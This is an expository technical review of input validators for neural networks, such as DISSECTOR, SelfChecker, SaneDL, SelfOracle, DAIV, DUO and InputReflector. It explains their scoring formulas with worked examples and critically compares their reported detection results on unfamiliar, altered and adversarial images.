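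SelfChecker chooses which layers to use by searching. It groups the held-out images by the class the subject model predicted and tries every combination of layers on each group. For each group, it keeps the combination whose majority vote gives the highest F1. The second and fifth layers might therefore check one predicted class while the last three check another. The same search would work with trained sub-models in place of SelfChecker's comparison with training images.

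Some layer combinations will do well in the search by luck, because there are so many candidates and so few images. Twenty layers allow 1,048,575 combinations, and SelfChecker's held-out set for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, contains 10,000 images, or about a hundred per class. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless report an F1 of 82% for the 20-layer network on separate test images, so overfitting did not ruin the result there. DISSECTOR has only three types of weight growth to choose from, which makes a lucky choice much less likely, but it applies one pattern of weights to every class.

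### Inputs far from the training data

The sub-models learn only from familiar data. According to *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production* (2021), DISSECTOR and SelfChecker both assume that the training and held-out data resemble what the subject model will receive in deployment. This assumption fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' aim of catching unexpected conditions. It is much less of a problem if the deviating inputs are ordinary images that the subject model gets wrong.

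Hein and colleagues' theorem, from the first section, helps explain the difficulty. If the subject model uses ReLU, the frozen layers and the new linear output layer together form another ReLU network. Under the theorem's mild condition, each sub-model therefore also assigns some class a probability close to 1 when an input is scaled up far enough, so adding softmax outputs does not remove the overconfidence that made a validator necessary.

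Disagreement between the sub-models and the subject model can still reveal the input. As a sub-model's certainty approaches 1, its layer score approaches 1 if the sub-model predicts the same class as the subject model and 0 if it predicts another. The validity score therefore approaches the weighted share of sub-models that agree with the subject model. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, an input on which only the first sub-model disagrees has a score near 5/6, or 0.83, which is higher than image A's 0.81. If all three agree, the score approaches 1.

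This is an extreme case, but Weiss and colleagues' measurements on digits are consistent with it. DISSECTOR was much worse at detecting images of clothing than ambiguous digits, presumably because the sub-models' probabilities are close together when a scrawl could be read as either of two digits.

In the same comparison, DISSECTOR did no better on MNIST than the unmodified network's top softmax probability. One likely reason is that it gives more weight to the last sub-models, which use nearly the same features as the subject model's own output. MNIST is also easy enough for small networks, whose few layers leave few places to attach a sub-model. The sub-models could help more with deeper networks and harder images.

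### What Wang and colleagues measured

Wang and colleagues report that DISSECTOR distinguished beyond-inputs from within-inputs with an average AUC of 0.8935 and a best of 0.9894, and outperformed the existing techniques they compared it with. On adversarial inputs, its average AUC was 0.9983. Their tests included CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which are much more complex than datasets of handwritten digits.

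To get a sense of what these values would mean for alarms, assume that the scores of within-inputs and beyond-inputs follow bell curves of equal width. The detection rates would then be:

| AUC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8935 (average) | 55% | 29% |
| 0.9894 (best) | 95% | 82% |
| 0.9983 (adversarial, average) | 99% | 97% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a validator with the average AUC would miss about seven in ten beyond-inputs, while one with the best AUC would miss fewer than two in ten. These figures are rough because they assume that scores follow bell curves, and real scores don't do so exactly.

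The adversarial result is plausible for a method that compares layers. An attacker who changes an image just enough to alter the final output has no reason to alter the sub-models' guesses. The early sub-models may therefore still recognise the original object, in which case the ratio for the false answer is low. But an attacker who knows about the sub-models can optimise against them and the network together, as Metzen and colleagues did when they attacked their own detector.

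DISSECTOR did worse on adversarial inputs in other researchers' tests. Weiss and colleagues measured an AUC of only 79% on adversarial digits. In their second paper, Xiao and colleagues report that their own validator's F1 on adversarial images was 34.54% higher than DISSECTOR's, and that the assumptions behind DISSECTOR fail in practice. Xiao and colleagues had a competing method to promote, and the attacks and networks differ between these studies, but 0.9983 still looks more like a result for particular attacks than a figure to expect against any adversary.

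Wang and colleagues also report that DISSECTOR raised a model's accuracy in use by up to 16% on CIFAR-100 and 20% on ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues point out in their second paper that DISSECTOR doesn't offer substitute answers. The gain must therefore come from withholding answers. Many of those answers would have been wrong, so accuracy is higher on the remaining inputs.

Such a gain means little without the share of inputs the validator rejected. Figures in Xiao and colleagues' first paper allow an estimate for one case, a 16-layer network on CIFAR-100 with DISSECTOR as its validator. The network classified 66.8% of 10,000 test images correctly. DISSECTOR flagged 82.8% of its errors and 23.8% of its correct answers, which leaves about 5,090 correct answers and 570 wrong ones. Accuracy on the accepted images would be about 90%, a gain of 23 percentage points, but the validator would have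 rejected 43% of the images. The network had classified more than a third of those rejected images correctly.

This may be a good trade-off for a system that can pass doubtful cases to a person, but it doesn't improve accuracy for one that has to act on every image.

### Choosing the weights and the threshold

Wang and colleagues could report AUC without choosing a threshold, but rejecting inputs requires one. Xiao and colleagues write in their first paper that DISSECTOR came without a threshold for separating beyond-inputs from within-inputs. In their second paper, they repeat that Wang and colleagues don't describe how to set the threshold and add that the right value will vary between models and datasets.

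To run DISSECTOR, Xiao and colleagues had to add their own procedure for choosing the type of weight growth and the threshold. For each dataset and network, they picked the type with the highest AUC on a held-out set, and the threshold between 0 and 1 with the highest F1.

Selecting the weights by AUC makes sense because weights can change the order of the inputs as well as their scores. The misread 9 from earlier has layer scores of 0.19, 0.61 and 0.89. An image that scores 0.60 at every layer has a combined score of 0.60 under either equal or linear weights. The 9 is more suspicious than that image under equal weights, where it scores 0.56, but less suspicious under linear weights, where it scores 0.68. Changing the threshold can't correct the order, so it is reasonable to settle the weights first.

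A ratio of one half means that a sub-model is undecided between the final answer and its rival. A weighted mean of one half has no such clear meaning, so it is not a natural threshold. In the example, the misread 9 and image A both pass at one half, while image B falls just below it with linear weights and just above it with exponential ones. The scores of normal inputs also depend on how early in the network the first sub-model sits, because an early sub-model with poor features lowers the scores of normal and deviating inputs alike.

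### Where sub-models can be used

DISSECTOR needs access to the subject model's activations, so it can't check a network available only through a service that returns answers. It also needs the model to output classes. Xiao and colleagues left it out of their self-driving experiments because those networks output a steering angle, which has no second most probable class.

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* describes DISSECTOR as applicable only to image models, but this restriction seems to apply to the existing implementation and tests more than to the idea. Neither the ratio nor the weighted mean involves pixels, and classifiers of sentences or tabular records also have internal layers and class probabilities, so in principle one could attach sub-models to them in the same way. The premise about confidence would still need to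 be tested again on each kind of network.

Early-exit networks also have output layers at intermediate points, which save time on easy inputs by letting computation stop once the network is confident enough in an intermediate answer. A validator could read the probabilities from these exits without training new sub-models. But designers often train the exits together with the rest of the network, and layers trained to produce early answers may show a different pattern of confidence from the frozen layers that DISSECTOR relies on.

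## Validators that reconstruct what they are shown

Unlike DISSECTOR, validators that learn to reproduce normal data don't need a subject model that outputs classes.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder, two networks that train together. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code. For an image with $N$ pixel values, the usual deviation score is the mean squared error between the original $x$ and the reconstruction $x'$:

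$$d(x,x')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

Training adjusts both networks to make this error small on normal data. It needs no labels and no examples of deviating inputs.

The code is too short to store an arbitrary image, so the autoencoder has to rely on regularities in its training data. Suppose every normal image has two equally bright pixels with values between 0.6 and 1. One number is then enough for the code. The encoder stores the average, and the decoder copies it into both pixels. The normal image (0.8, 0.8) comes back unchanged. The image (0.9, 0.1) comes back as (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.16, so a threshold of 0.05 would flag it.

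The autoencoder also reproduces the image (0.1, 0.1) exactly, although it is far darker than anything in the training data. The autoencoder has learned that the two pixels match, but it can reproduce matching pixels of any brightness, so it detects only deviations that its code can't express.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a small region instead of a point. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the decoder receives a random draw from that curve. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, that grows as these curves move away from mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty is therefore larger when the encoder gives each training image its own isolated code.

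### SaneDL: autoencoders between the layers

SaneDL, a tool by Lu and colleagues, inserts autoencoders between a network's layers as learned assertions. Each autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activations that one layer produces on the training data. For a new input, its reconstruction error serves as a deviation score. Each score has its own threshold, set at a multiple of the average error on the training data, and SaneDL raises an alarm if any score exceeds its threshold.

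The tests of SaneDL used classifiers for clothing and for German traffic signs, with some of the test images replaced by images from an unrelated dataset.

| Subject model | Normal inputs | Deviating inputs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Clothing | Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 1.6% | 99.8% |
| AlexNet | Clothing | Handwritten digits | 99.8% | 2.2% | 99.9% |
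| AlexNet | Traffic signs | Brand logos | 94.5% | 10.0% | 98.1% |
| VGG16 | Traffic signs | Brand logos | 92.7% | 8.0% | 97.2% |

The AUC values are high, but SaneDL rejected about one in ten or twelve genuine traffic signs. Requiring an input to pass every check tends to increase false alarms. If five autoencoders each independently flagged 2% of normal inputs, together they would flag 9.6%. Lu and colleagues don't report how many autoencoders they used.

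The test is also easy, because a brand logo differs from a traffic sign much more than a dirty or faded sign does. The paper is short, does not compare its validator with another, and appeared among the late-breaking results at ASE (2019), a software engineering conference.

### SelfOracle: camera frames from a simulated car

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) presents SelfOracle, which reconstructs images from a car's camera. The study used three networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, that steer a car in a simulator made by the online school Udacity. To collect normal data, Stocco and Calzana drove ten laps on each of three tracks in good conditions and recorded 124,638 images.

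The reconstructors tried on these images included a VAE, a plain autoencoder with one hidden layer, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts the current frame from the frames before it. The deviation score is the mean squared error over all pixels and colour channels, averaged over the last few frames so that one odd frame doesn't raise an alarm.

For the test, each network drove each track once in normal conditions and seven times in darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination of these, for a total of 72 simulations. An input counted as deviating here if the car was about to crash or leave the road, whatever the image looked like. The validator had to raise an alarm within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the accident.

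The table gives the results across all three driving networks for a target false-alarm rate of 5% in normal driving. DeepRoad, an earlier validator, compares an image's features with those of training images. Stocco and Calzana reimplemented it because its code was not available.

| Validator | AUC | Detection rate | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
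| SelfOracle with VAE | 92.4% | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| SelfOracle with plain autoencoder | 90.7% | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| SelfOracle with LSTM | 91.5% | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepRoad | 79.9% | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The paper's headline result is the 77% detection rate. Its introduction reports this with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but the detailed results give 4.6% at that setting. When the target false-alarm rate was 1%, the VAE raised false alarms in only 0.2% of normal windows and detected 55.9% of the coming accidents.

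In changed conditions, the VAE raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones, for a precision of 28%. Many of the false alarms presumably came while the car was driving safely through heavy rain or darkness. Those alarms would count as correct if the aim were to find out-of-distribution frames.

The LSTM ranked frames nearly as well as the VAE but caught fewer than one accident in ten. It raised no false alarms in normal driving, so its threshold was much too high for the 5% target. A lower threshold would have caught many more accidents without any change to the network.

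Stocco and Calzana also report that SelfOracle can predict accidents up to six seconds ahead, with little loss of accuracy as the warning time grows. They caution that this may be partly because rain or darkness increased smoothly in the simulation, so frames long before an accident already looked abnormal. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) kept the 77% and the six seconds in the published version. In its abstract, they still claim better results than DeepRoad but drop the preprint's "factor almost equal to 3". Stocco (2022) later used SelfOracle as the baseline for a new method in *ThirdEye*.

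### Checking the input or checking the activations

SelfOracle scores each frame without using the subject model, so the score is the same whichever network is driving. It therefore works with networks whose internals are inaccessible and with networks that output a steering angle. Developers can also replace the driving network without retraining the validator, as long as the training data stay the same.

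The disadvantage is that SelfOracle can't account for what a particular network can handle. In the simulations, Chauffeur had 121 windows that preceded an accident, while DAVE-2 had 196 and Epoch had 209. With the VAE and the 5% target, precision was 33% for DAVE-2 and 32% for Epoch, but only 20% for Chauffeur. Bad weather raised alarms for Chauffeur too, even though it drove better, and a larger share of its alarms were unnecessary.

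SaneDL's autoencoders reconstruct the subject model's activations, so they need retraining whenever the network is retrained. Using activations lets SaneDL detect when an ordinary-looking input produces unusual ones, which an autoencoder on the raw pixels can't do. However, SaneDL can miss a deviation that the network has already discarded by the layer being checked.

Two results for the same pair of datasets suggest that activations can be much more informative than pixels. Weiss and colleagues' autoencoder, which worked on the raw images, detected digits among clothing no better than chance, while SaneDL, which used activations, had an AUC above 99%. A clothing classifier probably responds to the thin strokes of a digit with activations unlike those for any garment, even though an autoencoder can easily reconstruct the strokes. But the two studies used different autoencoders and networks,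 and neither compared the two approaches.

### DAIV: judging generated test images

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, built a validator that checks the output of test generators before deployment. Later papers call it DAIV. A generated image that makes a classifier fail is of little use to developers if the classifier was never meant to handle it.

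DAIV's VAE learns from the same training data as the classifier under test. Its decoder outputs a mean $\hat\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$ for every pixel instead of a single value. The score is the probability of the original image under these bell curves. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is

$$-\sum_i\left[\frac{(x_i-\hat\mu_i)^2}{2\hat\sigma_i^2}+\log\hat\sigma_i\right]$$

An error lowers this validity score more where the decoder predicts a small standard deviation. If a pixel is off by 0.1, the first term is 2 when the standard deviation is 0.05 and 0.125 when it is 0.2. The second term penalises a decoder that predicts a large standard deviation everywhere.

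With digits as the normal images and clothing as the out-of-distribution set, DAIV wrongly rejected 0.3% of the digits and wrongly accepted 1.4% of the clothing images. With SVHN house numbers as the normal images and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set, it wrongly rejected 2.4% and wrongly accepted 6.2%. These results are probably somewhat optimistic because the thresholds were chosen using the same pairs of datasets.

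Dola and colleagues applied DAIV to images that three generators had produced to test eight classifiers. On average, it judged 42% of them invalid. The rate varied greatly with the kind of change. On MNIST, DAIV judged over 90% of images invalid when DeepXplore altered small patches of pixels, but under 1% when it added "blackout" squares. DAIV rejected every image from another generator, DeepConcolic.

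Developers often judge a set of tests by its neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a set level. For the smallest digit classifier, the DeepXplore images that the validator accepted as valid covered 38.5% of the neurons, and those it rejected as invalid covered 55.8%. A developer who picked tests for their coverage would therefore favour the invalid ones.

Dola and colleagues also added DAIV's score to DeepXplore's search, so that it looked for images that were both likely under the VAE and misclassified. This produced 5.6 times as many valid images for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN, and the average time per valid image fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. Because the same VAE guided the search and checked the results, these figures don't show that people would find the new images more readable. The 42% has a similar limitation, since DAIV's verdicts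 matched those of human judges on only about two thirds of the digits in Riccio and Tonella's study.

### Replacing the VAE with PixelCNN++

To see how much the verdicts depend on the VAE, Dola and colleagues repeated the test with PixelCNN++. This network doesn't compress and rebuild the image. It predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the probabilities:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

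They trained it on the same data and chose its threshold in the same way.

| | VAE | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| F1, digits against clothing | 99% | 99% |
| F1, house numbers against CIFAR-10 | 94% | 92% |
| DLFuzz digits judged invalid | 36–46% for three classifiers, under 1% for the fourth | 100% |
| DLFuzz house numbers judged invalid | 9–20% | Over 60% |
| DeepConcolic images judged invalid | 100% | 100% |

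For DeepXplore, by contrast, PixelCNN++ rejected fewer images than the VAE did. Dola and colleagues conclude that both models find many invalid images, but the number depends on the model.

The VAE and PixelCNN++ are almost equally good at telling digits from clothing, yet of the DLFuzz digits aimed at one classifier, the VAE accepts nearly all and PixelCNN++ rejects every one. Good results on a clearly different dataset are therefore a poor guide to how a validator will treat slightly altered images. The two may disagree because DLFuzz adds noise to an existing image, and PixelCNN++ may assign a very low probability to faint specks on a plain black background that the VAE tolerates. In Riccio and Tonella's study, people judged all the DLFuzz digits valid, which favours the VAE if readability is the standard.

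### When unfamiliar images are easy to reconstruct

The main objection to these validators is that reconstruction error partly measures how difficult an image is, whether or not it is familiar. The dark two-pixel image from earlier and the digits that passed Weiss and colleagues' clothing autoencoder are both examples. A related problem is that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can give SVHN's house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10's own images, which makes it hard to find any useful threshold. Dola and colleagues chose MNIST and SVHN partly for this reason.

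Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, analyse the problem for diffusion models, which have replaced autoencoders in much of this work. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To validate an input, one adds noise to it, lets the model remove the noise, and measures how much the result differs from the original. Like an autoencoder's short code, the noise destroys detail that the model has to restore from what it learned in training.

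Their result concerns an ideal denoiser, one that makes the smallest possible average error on normal data. Let $e_{\text{normal}}$ be that error, and $e_{\text{new}}$ the error that a second ideal denoiser, built for the unfamiliar images, would make on those. If the first denoiser processes both kinds of image, its average errors differ by

$$\text{error on unfamiliar}-\text{error on normal}=(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{normal}})+m$$

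where $m$ is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser. It is never negative, but the term in brackets can be. If the unfamiliar images are easy enough to denoise, the whole difference is negative, and the validator ranks them as more normal than the normal ones.

In a simplified version of their example, every normal input is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and every unfamiliar input is 0. Heavy noise hides which normal value an input started from, so the denoiser predicts roughly their average, 0. Its squared error is then about 1 on normal inputs and about 0 on unfamiliar ones. Under light noise, it moves each noisy input to the nearer of −1 and 1, so unfamiliar inputs have the larger error, as they should. The denoiser is already ideal, so more training data or a larger network would not help.

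### Diffusion-based successors

DUO, the validator that Javid and colleagues propose, adds a second score, which measures sensitivity. It changes the noisy input slightly in 32 random directions and measures how strongly the activations in one of the diffusion model's middle layers respond. In the example, a small push changes the denoiser's prediction most when the input is near 0, so sensitivity can reveal an input that the reconstruction error misses. DUO combines the two scores in a weighted average, with weights chosen on normal data only. Like SelfOracle, it does not use the subject model.

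The table compares its AUC with that of DDPM-OOD, an earlier diffusion-based validator that relies on reconstruction error. CelebA is a collection of face photographs.

| Normal images | Unfamiliar images | DDPM-OOD | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 64.2% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 49.6% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 65.7% |
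| Average of 12 pairs | | 81.7% | 89.7% |

Reconstruction error works very well on some pairs of datasets and no better than guessing on others. DDPM-OOD detects house numbers among CIFAR-10 images well, so at least some reconstructors can detect simple unfamiliar images. Dola and colleagues avoided this combination. DUO is better on average but still close to guessing at detecting faces among CIFAR-100 images.

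*Beyond Penalization* (2026) takes a more favourable view of reconstruction, describing the error from a single denoising step as a reliable general indicator. Using this error, it reports results that match or exceed those of older detectors on three standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain records of network connections and heart measurements, not images, and Javid and colleagues' results are evidence against the claim that the indicator is general.

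Diffusion-based validators are also slow. On a data-centre graphics processor, DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image, DDPM-OOD takes 3.62 seconds, and LMD takes more than three minutes. SelfOracle's simulator produced 10 to 12 frames per second, so even DUO could check only about one frame in three.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes some newer detectors that use the process of adding noise instead of reconstruction. One of these, DiffPath, scores the path an image takes through the diffusion process. In Javid and colleagues' comparison, it detects faces among CIFAR-100 images with an AUC of 88.7%, compared with 54.4% for DUO. When the normal images are house numbers, however, its AUC for faces is 32.8%, while plain reconstruction error reaches 99.6%.

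## Validators based on density, distance or learned confidence

A validator can compare the activations a new input produces in the subject model with those recorded from training images, which represent normal behaviour, without reconstructing anything. Deep Validation draws a boundary around the recorded activations, SelfChecker estimates their density around the new input's activations, and InputReflector measures the distance to the nearest one. ConfidNet instead learns to predict the probability that the subject model gives to the right answer.

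### Deep Validation: a boundary for each class and layer

*Deep Validation* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) aims to detect corner cases, unusual but realistic inputs on which a system is likely to fail. Like SaneDL, it uses training data to learn checks on the network's internal layers. According to AISecPaperShare, in *[dsn’19] Deep Validation*, a blog post about the paper, the method is based on the observation that images of different classes activate different patterns of neurons and take different paths through the layers.

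Deep Validation therefore learns what is normal separately for every class at every layer, using one-class support vector machines. An ordinary support vector machine finds a boundary between two groups of examples. The one-class version has examples of only one group and finds a boundary that encloses most of them. A common form computes

$$g(h)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2}-\rho$$

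for a list of activations $h$. Each training example $h_i$ contributes a bump of height $\alpha_i$, and $\gamma$ controls the width of the bumps. Training chooses the heights, most of which are zero, and the cut-off $\rho$. The result is positive inside the boundary and negative outside it.

For a new image, Deep Validation adds up the signed distances from the boundary at each layer and raises an alarm if the total, called the deviation score, exceeds a threshold. If distances outside the boundary count as positive and three layers give −0.4, 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.3 would flag the image.

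Because the distances are added, negative distances in some layers can offset a positive one in another. Distances of −0.5, −0.5 and 0.9 give a score of −0.1 and no alarm, although the third layer's activations are just as unusual as before. SaneDL's rule of raising an alarm when any single check fails would catch this image but also tends to raise more false alarms. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses an idea related to *Deep Validation*'s class-specific paths.

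### SelfChecker: from densities to a vote

SelfChecker also keeps a separate record for each class and layer, but it compares the classes with one another. For each class, it estimates how densely the training activations lie around the new image's activations. With a single neuron, the estimate is

$$\hat f(v)=\frac{1}{mh}\sum_{i=1}^{m}K\!\left(\frac{v-v_i}{h}\right),\qquad K(u)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-u^2/2}$$

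where $v$ is the new activation and $v_1,\dots,v_m$ are the activations of the $m$ training images in that class. This method, kernel density estimation, puts a bell curve on every training value and averages the curves. The bandwidth $h$ sets their width. The class with the highest density is the layer's inferred class.

Suppose three training images of a 1 gave activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three of a 7 gave 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. A new image gives 0.6.

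| Bandwidth | Density for 1 | Density for 7 | Inferred class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.33 | 2.42 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 2.66 | 1.08 | 1 |

With the wider curves, the three nearby 7s outweigh the single 1 that matches exactly, but with the narrower curves they don't. SelfChecker sets the width of the curves, called the bandwidth, by Scott's rule, a standard formula that uses the number of examples and dimensions.

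Density estimates become unreliable in many dimensions, and real layers have many neurons. Xiao and colleagues reduce the number of dimensions by averaging each convolutional filter's output over the image and dropping neurons whose activation variance is below 0.00001. Even so, they have only 400 training images per class in CIFAR-100 from which to estimate each density.

The vote uses the layers that the search on held-out images selected for the predicted class. If $\hat y$ is the subject model's answer, the validity score is

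$$\delta=\frac{\text{number of selected layers whose inferred class is }\hat y}{\text{number of selected layers}}$$

Suppose the subject model labels the new image a 1, and the four selected layers infer 7, 7, 1 and 1. Then $\delta$ is 2/4, a tie. In their text, Xiao and colleagues describe an alarm only when $\delta$ is below one half, but their algorithms also raise one on a tie, so this image raises a provisional alarm.

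The second check then decides whether the alarm stands. It looks at the held-out images that the subject model also called 1 and that also raised a provisional alarm. Say there were 20, of which eight really were 1s, nine were 7s and three were other digits. For each possible true digit, SelfChecker has searched for the layers that infer it most accurately. Let that accuracy be 90% for the 1s and 80% for the 7s. The weights are

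$$w_1=\frac{8\times0.9}{20}=0.36,\qquad w_7=\frac{9\times0.8}{20-8}=0.60$$

The second denominator leaves out the eight false alarms. If two of the four layers chosen for 1 infer a 1, that digit scores 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18. If two of the three layers chosen for 7 infer a 7, that digit scores 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.40. If no other digit scores higher, SelfChecker keeps the alarm and gives 7 as the substitute answer. If 1 had scored highest, SelfChecker would have cancelled the alarm. The same procedure can raise an alarm when the first vote did not.

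### How well the vote works

Across ten combinations of dataset and network, SelfChecker caught an average of 60.6% of the subject models' errors, with a false-alarm rate of 2.0% and an F1 of 68.1%. The choice of layers and the second check both matter, as the results for a 16-layer network on Fashion-MNIST show:

| Layers in the vote | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33.4% | 2.5% | 39.3% |
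| Random, as many as the search selects | 44.8% | 5.1% | 40.4% |
| Selected by the search | 50.7% | 3.5% | 49.9% |
| Selected, with the second check | 46.9% | 0.9% | 58.7% |

Using every layer is no better than picking layers at random. Searching for which layers to use adds about ten points of F1, but the work required roughly doubles with each extra layer. The second check adds about nine more points.

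In their second paper, Xiao and colleagues added two more combinations, and the average false-alarm rate rose to 5.8%. Nearly all the increase came from an 8-layer network that classified only 44% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. SelfChecker caught 92.3% of the network's errors but also flagged 48.5% of its correct answers. The F1 score was 80.1%, compared with 71.8% for flagging every image, a baseline that is high because the network made so many errors.

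The steering networks DAVE-2 and Chauffeur predict steering angles, so their layers cannot vote on a class. SelfChecker instead fits a curve to the densities of held-out images and treats a layer as abnormal if its density falls in the lowest 5%. It caught 201 of DAVE-2's 203 anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 9.4%, and 93.4% of Chauffeur's with a rate of 4.6%. Because anomalies were rare, only about a third of the alarms for DAVE-2 and a quarter of those for Chauffeur were correct. Without the second check, the false-alarm rate for Chauffeur was 36.2%.

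### Why unfamiliar inputs weaken the vote

SelfChecker needs deployment data to resemble its training data partly because its vote uses only the order of the densities, not their size. A shirt shown to a digit classifier may produce activations unlike those of any digit. The densities for all ten digits are then tiny, but one is still the largest, and the layer infers that digit. If most selected layers infer the digit that the subject model chose, SelfChecker raises no alarm. Softmax has the same weakness. Deep Validation's distances keep the information about size that the vote discards.

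Xiao and colleagues initially found that SelfChecker performed about as well after they added slight random noise to test images, even though the noise was enough to move the activations away from those of the training data.

Larger changes gave a different result in *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production*. Members of the same group blurred, brightened or zoomed each test image, or changed its contrast, until the classifier misclassified it, which is the kind of error SelfChecker is meant to catch. SelfChecker separated these images from unaltered ones with an average AUC of only about 61%. If that AUC comes from the yes-or-no alarms, as seems likely, SelfChecker flagged altered images only about 21 percentage points more often than unaltered ones.

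The same voting mechanism worked better on adversarial images. In Xiao and colleagues' second paper, it caught 70.1% of them on average, with a false-alarm rate of 4.1%. As with DISSECTOR, the internal layers may still recognise the original object after an attack, whereas heavy blur affects every layer.

### SelfChecker++: replacing the input after an alarm

SelfChecker++, the system in that second paper, is an attempt to relax the assumption about deployment data. When an image raises an alarm, SelfChecker++ generates a similar image that looks more like the training data and passes the new image to the subject model in place of the original.

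The replacement comes from a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image, and the discriminator tries to distinguish generated images from real ones. After training on the subject model's training data, the generator produces images that resemble that data. Given an input $x$ that has raised an alarm, SelfChecker++ searches for the closest image that the generator can produce:

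$$z^*=\arg\min_z \lVert G(z)-x\rVert^2$$

The search starts from two random points and takes 200 small steps from each, in the direction that reduces the difference. The subject model then classifies $G(z^*)$, and this label replaces the original one. In one of the paper's examples, a blurred 2 that the model had labelled a 6 becomes a sharper 2, which the model labels correctly.

The table shows accuracy on test sets that include adversarial images, averaged over four methods of attack.

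| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject model alone | 51.6% | 46.3% | 48.2% |
| With SelfChecker's substitute answers | 54.5% | 48.8% | 50.2% |
| With replacement images after an alarm | 83.9% | 67.7% | 57.1% |
| With replacement images for every input | 73.4% | 65.2% | 27.2% |

Replacing images with generated ones works much better than weighing the layers' votes, especially on digits. The gain is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the generated images are evidently poor substitutes for real photographs. Replacing every CIFAR-10 image lowers accuracy to 27.2%, far below the subject model's accuracy alone. Xiao and colleagues attribute such losses to features that the generated images lack.

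The generator only partly addresses the objection because it does not change which images raise an alarm. An altered image that passes the vote is never replaced. The abstract says the method makes the model "immune to adversarial attacks", which is hard to reconcile with the three in ten adversarial images that raised no alarm.

Replacing an input is also risky when the input has no valid label. If the input is a shirt, a generator trained on digits can only produce a digit as the nearest match, and the subject model may then label that digit with high confidence. The difference between $G(z^*)$ and $x$ could serve as a deviation score, as reconstruction error does for an autoencoder, but SelfChecker++ does not use it that way.

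Generating a replacement takes 42 to 217 milliseconds, depending on the network, compared with 26 to 43 milliseconds for SelfChecker's whole check.

### InputReflector: distance to the nearest training image

InputReflector, the tool presented in *Generalizing Neural Networks by Reflecting Deviating Data in Production*, learns from altered images in advance. It divides inputs into normal images, altered images that a person could still recognise, and foreign images, which come from another dataset or are altered beyond recognition. This lets it treat altered and foreign images differently after an alarm.

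To tell them apart, InputReflector trains a Siamese network, which applies the same weights to several inputs and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers. The network reuses the subject model's feature-extraction layers and adds new layers after them. InputReflector therefore needs access to the subject model's internals, although the paper describes its approach as treating the model as a black box.

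Training uses normal images, blurred copies $x'$ and very blurred copies $x''$. Let $f(a,b)$ be the squared distance between the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, and let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be two different normal images of the same class as the blurred copies. Training minimises

$$\begin{aligned}L={}&\max\big(f(x_i,x_j)-f(x_i,x')+m_1,\,0\big)\\&+\max\big(f(x_i,x')-f(x_i,x_j)-m_2,\,0\big)\\&+\max\big(f(x_i,x_j)-f(x_i,x'')+m_2,\,0\big)\end{aligned}$$

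The margins $m_1<m_2$ are fixed in advance. Suppose they are 1 and 3 and the two normal images are 0.5 apart. The loss is zero if the blurred copy lies between 1.5 and 3.5 from $x_i$ and the very blurred copy lies at least 3.5 away. If the copies are instead 1.2 and 3.0 away, the three loss terms are 0.3, 0 and 0.5, and training pushes both copies further from $x_i$.

In deployment, the deviation score is the distance from the new image $x$ to the nearest training image:

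$$d(x)=\min_t f(x,x_t)$$

An image counts as normal if $d(x)$ is below a cut-off $K_{\text{in}}$, as altered if $d(x)$ is between $K_{\text{in}}$ and a larger cut-off $K_{\text{out}}$, and as foreign if $d(x)$ is above $K_{\text{out}}$. Both cut-offs come from distances between held-out and training images.

InputReflector rejects foreign images. For an altered image, a second trained network finds the most similar training image, and InputReflector returns that image's label as the answer. SelfChecker++ also replaces the suspicious input, but with a generated image.

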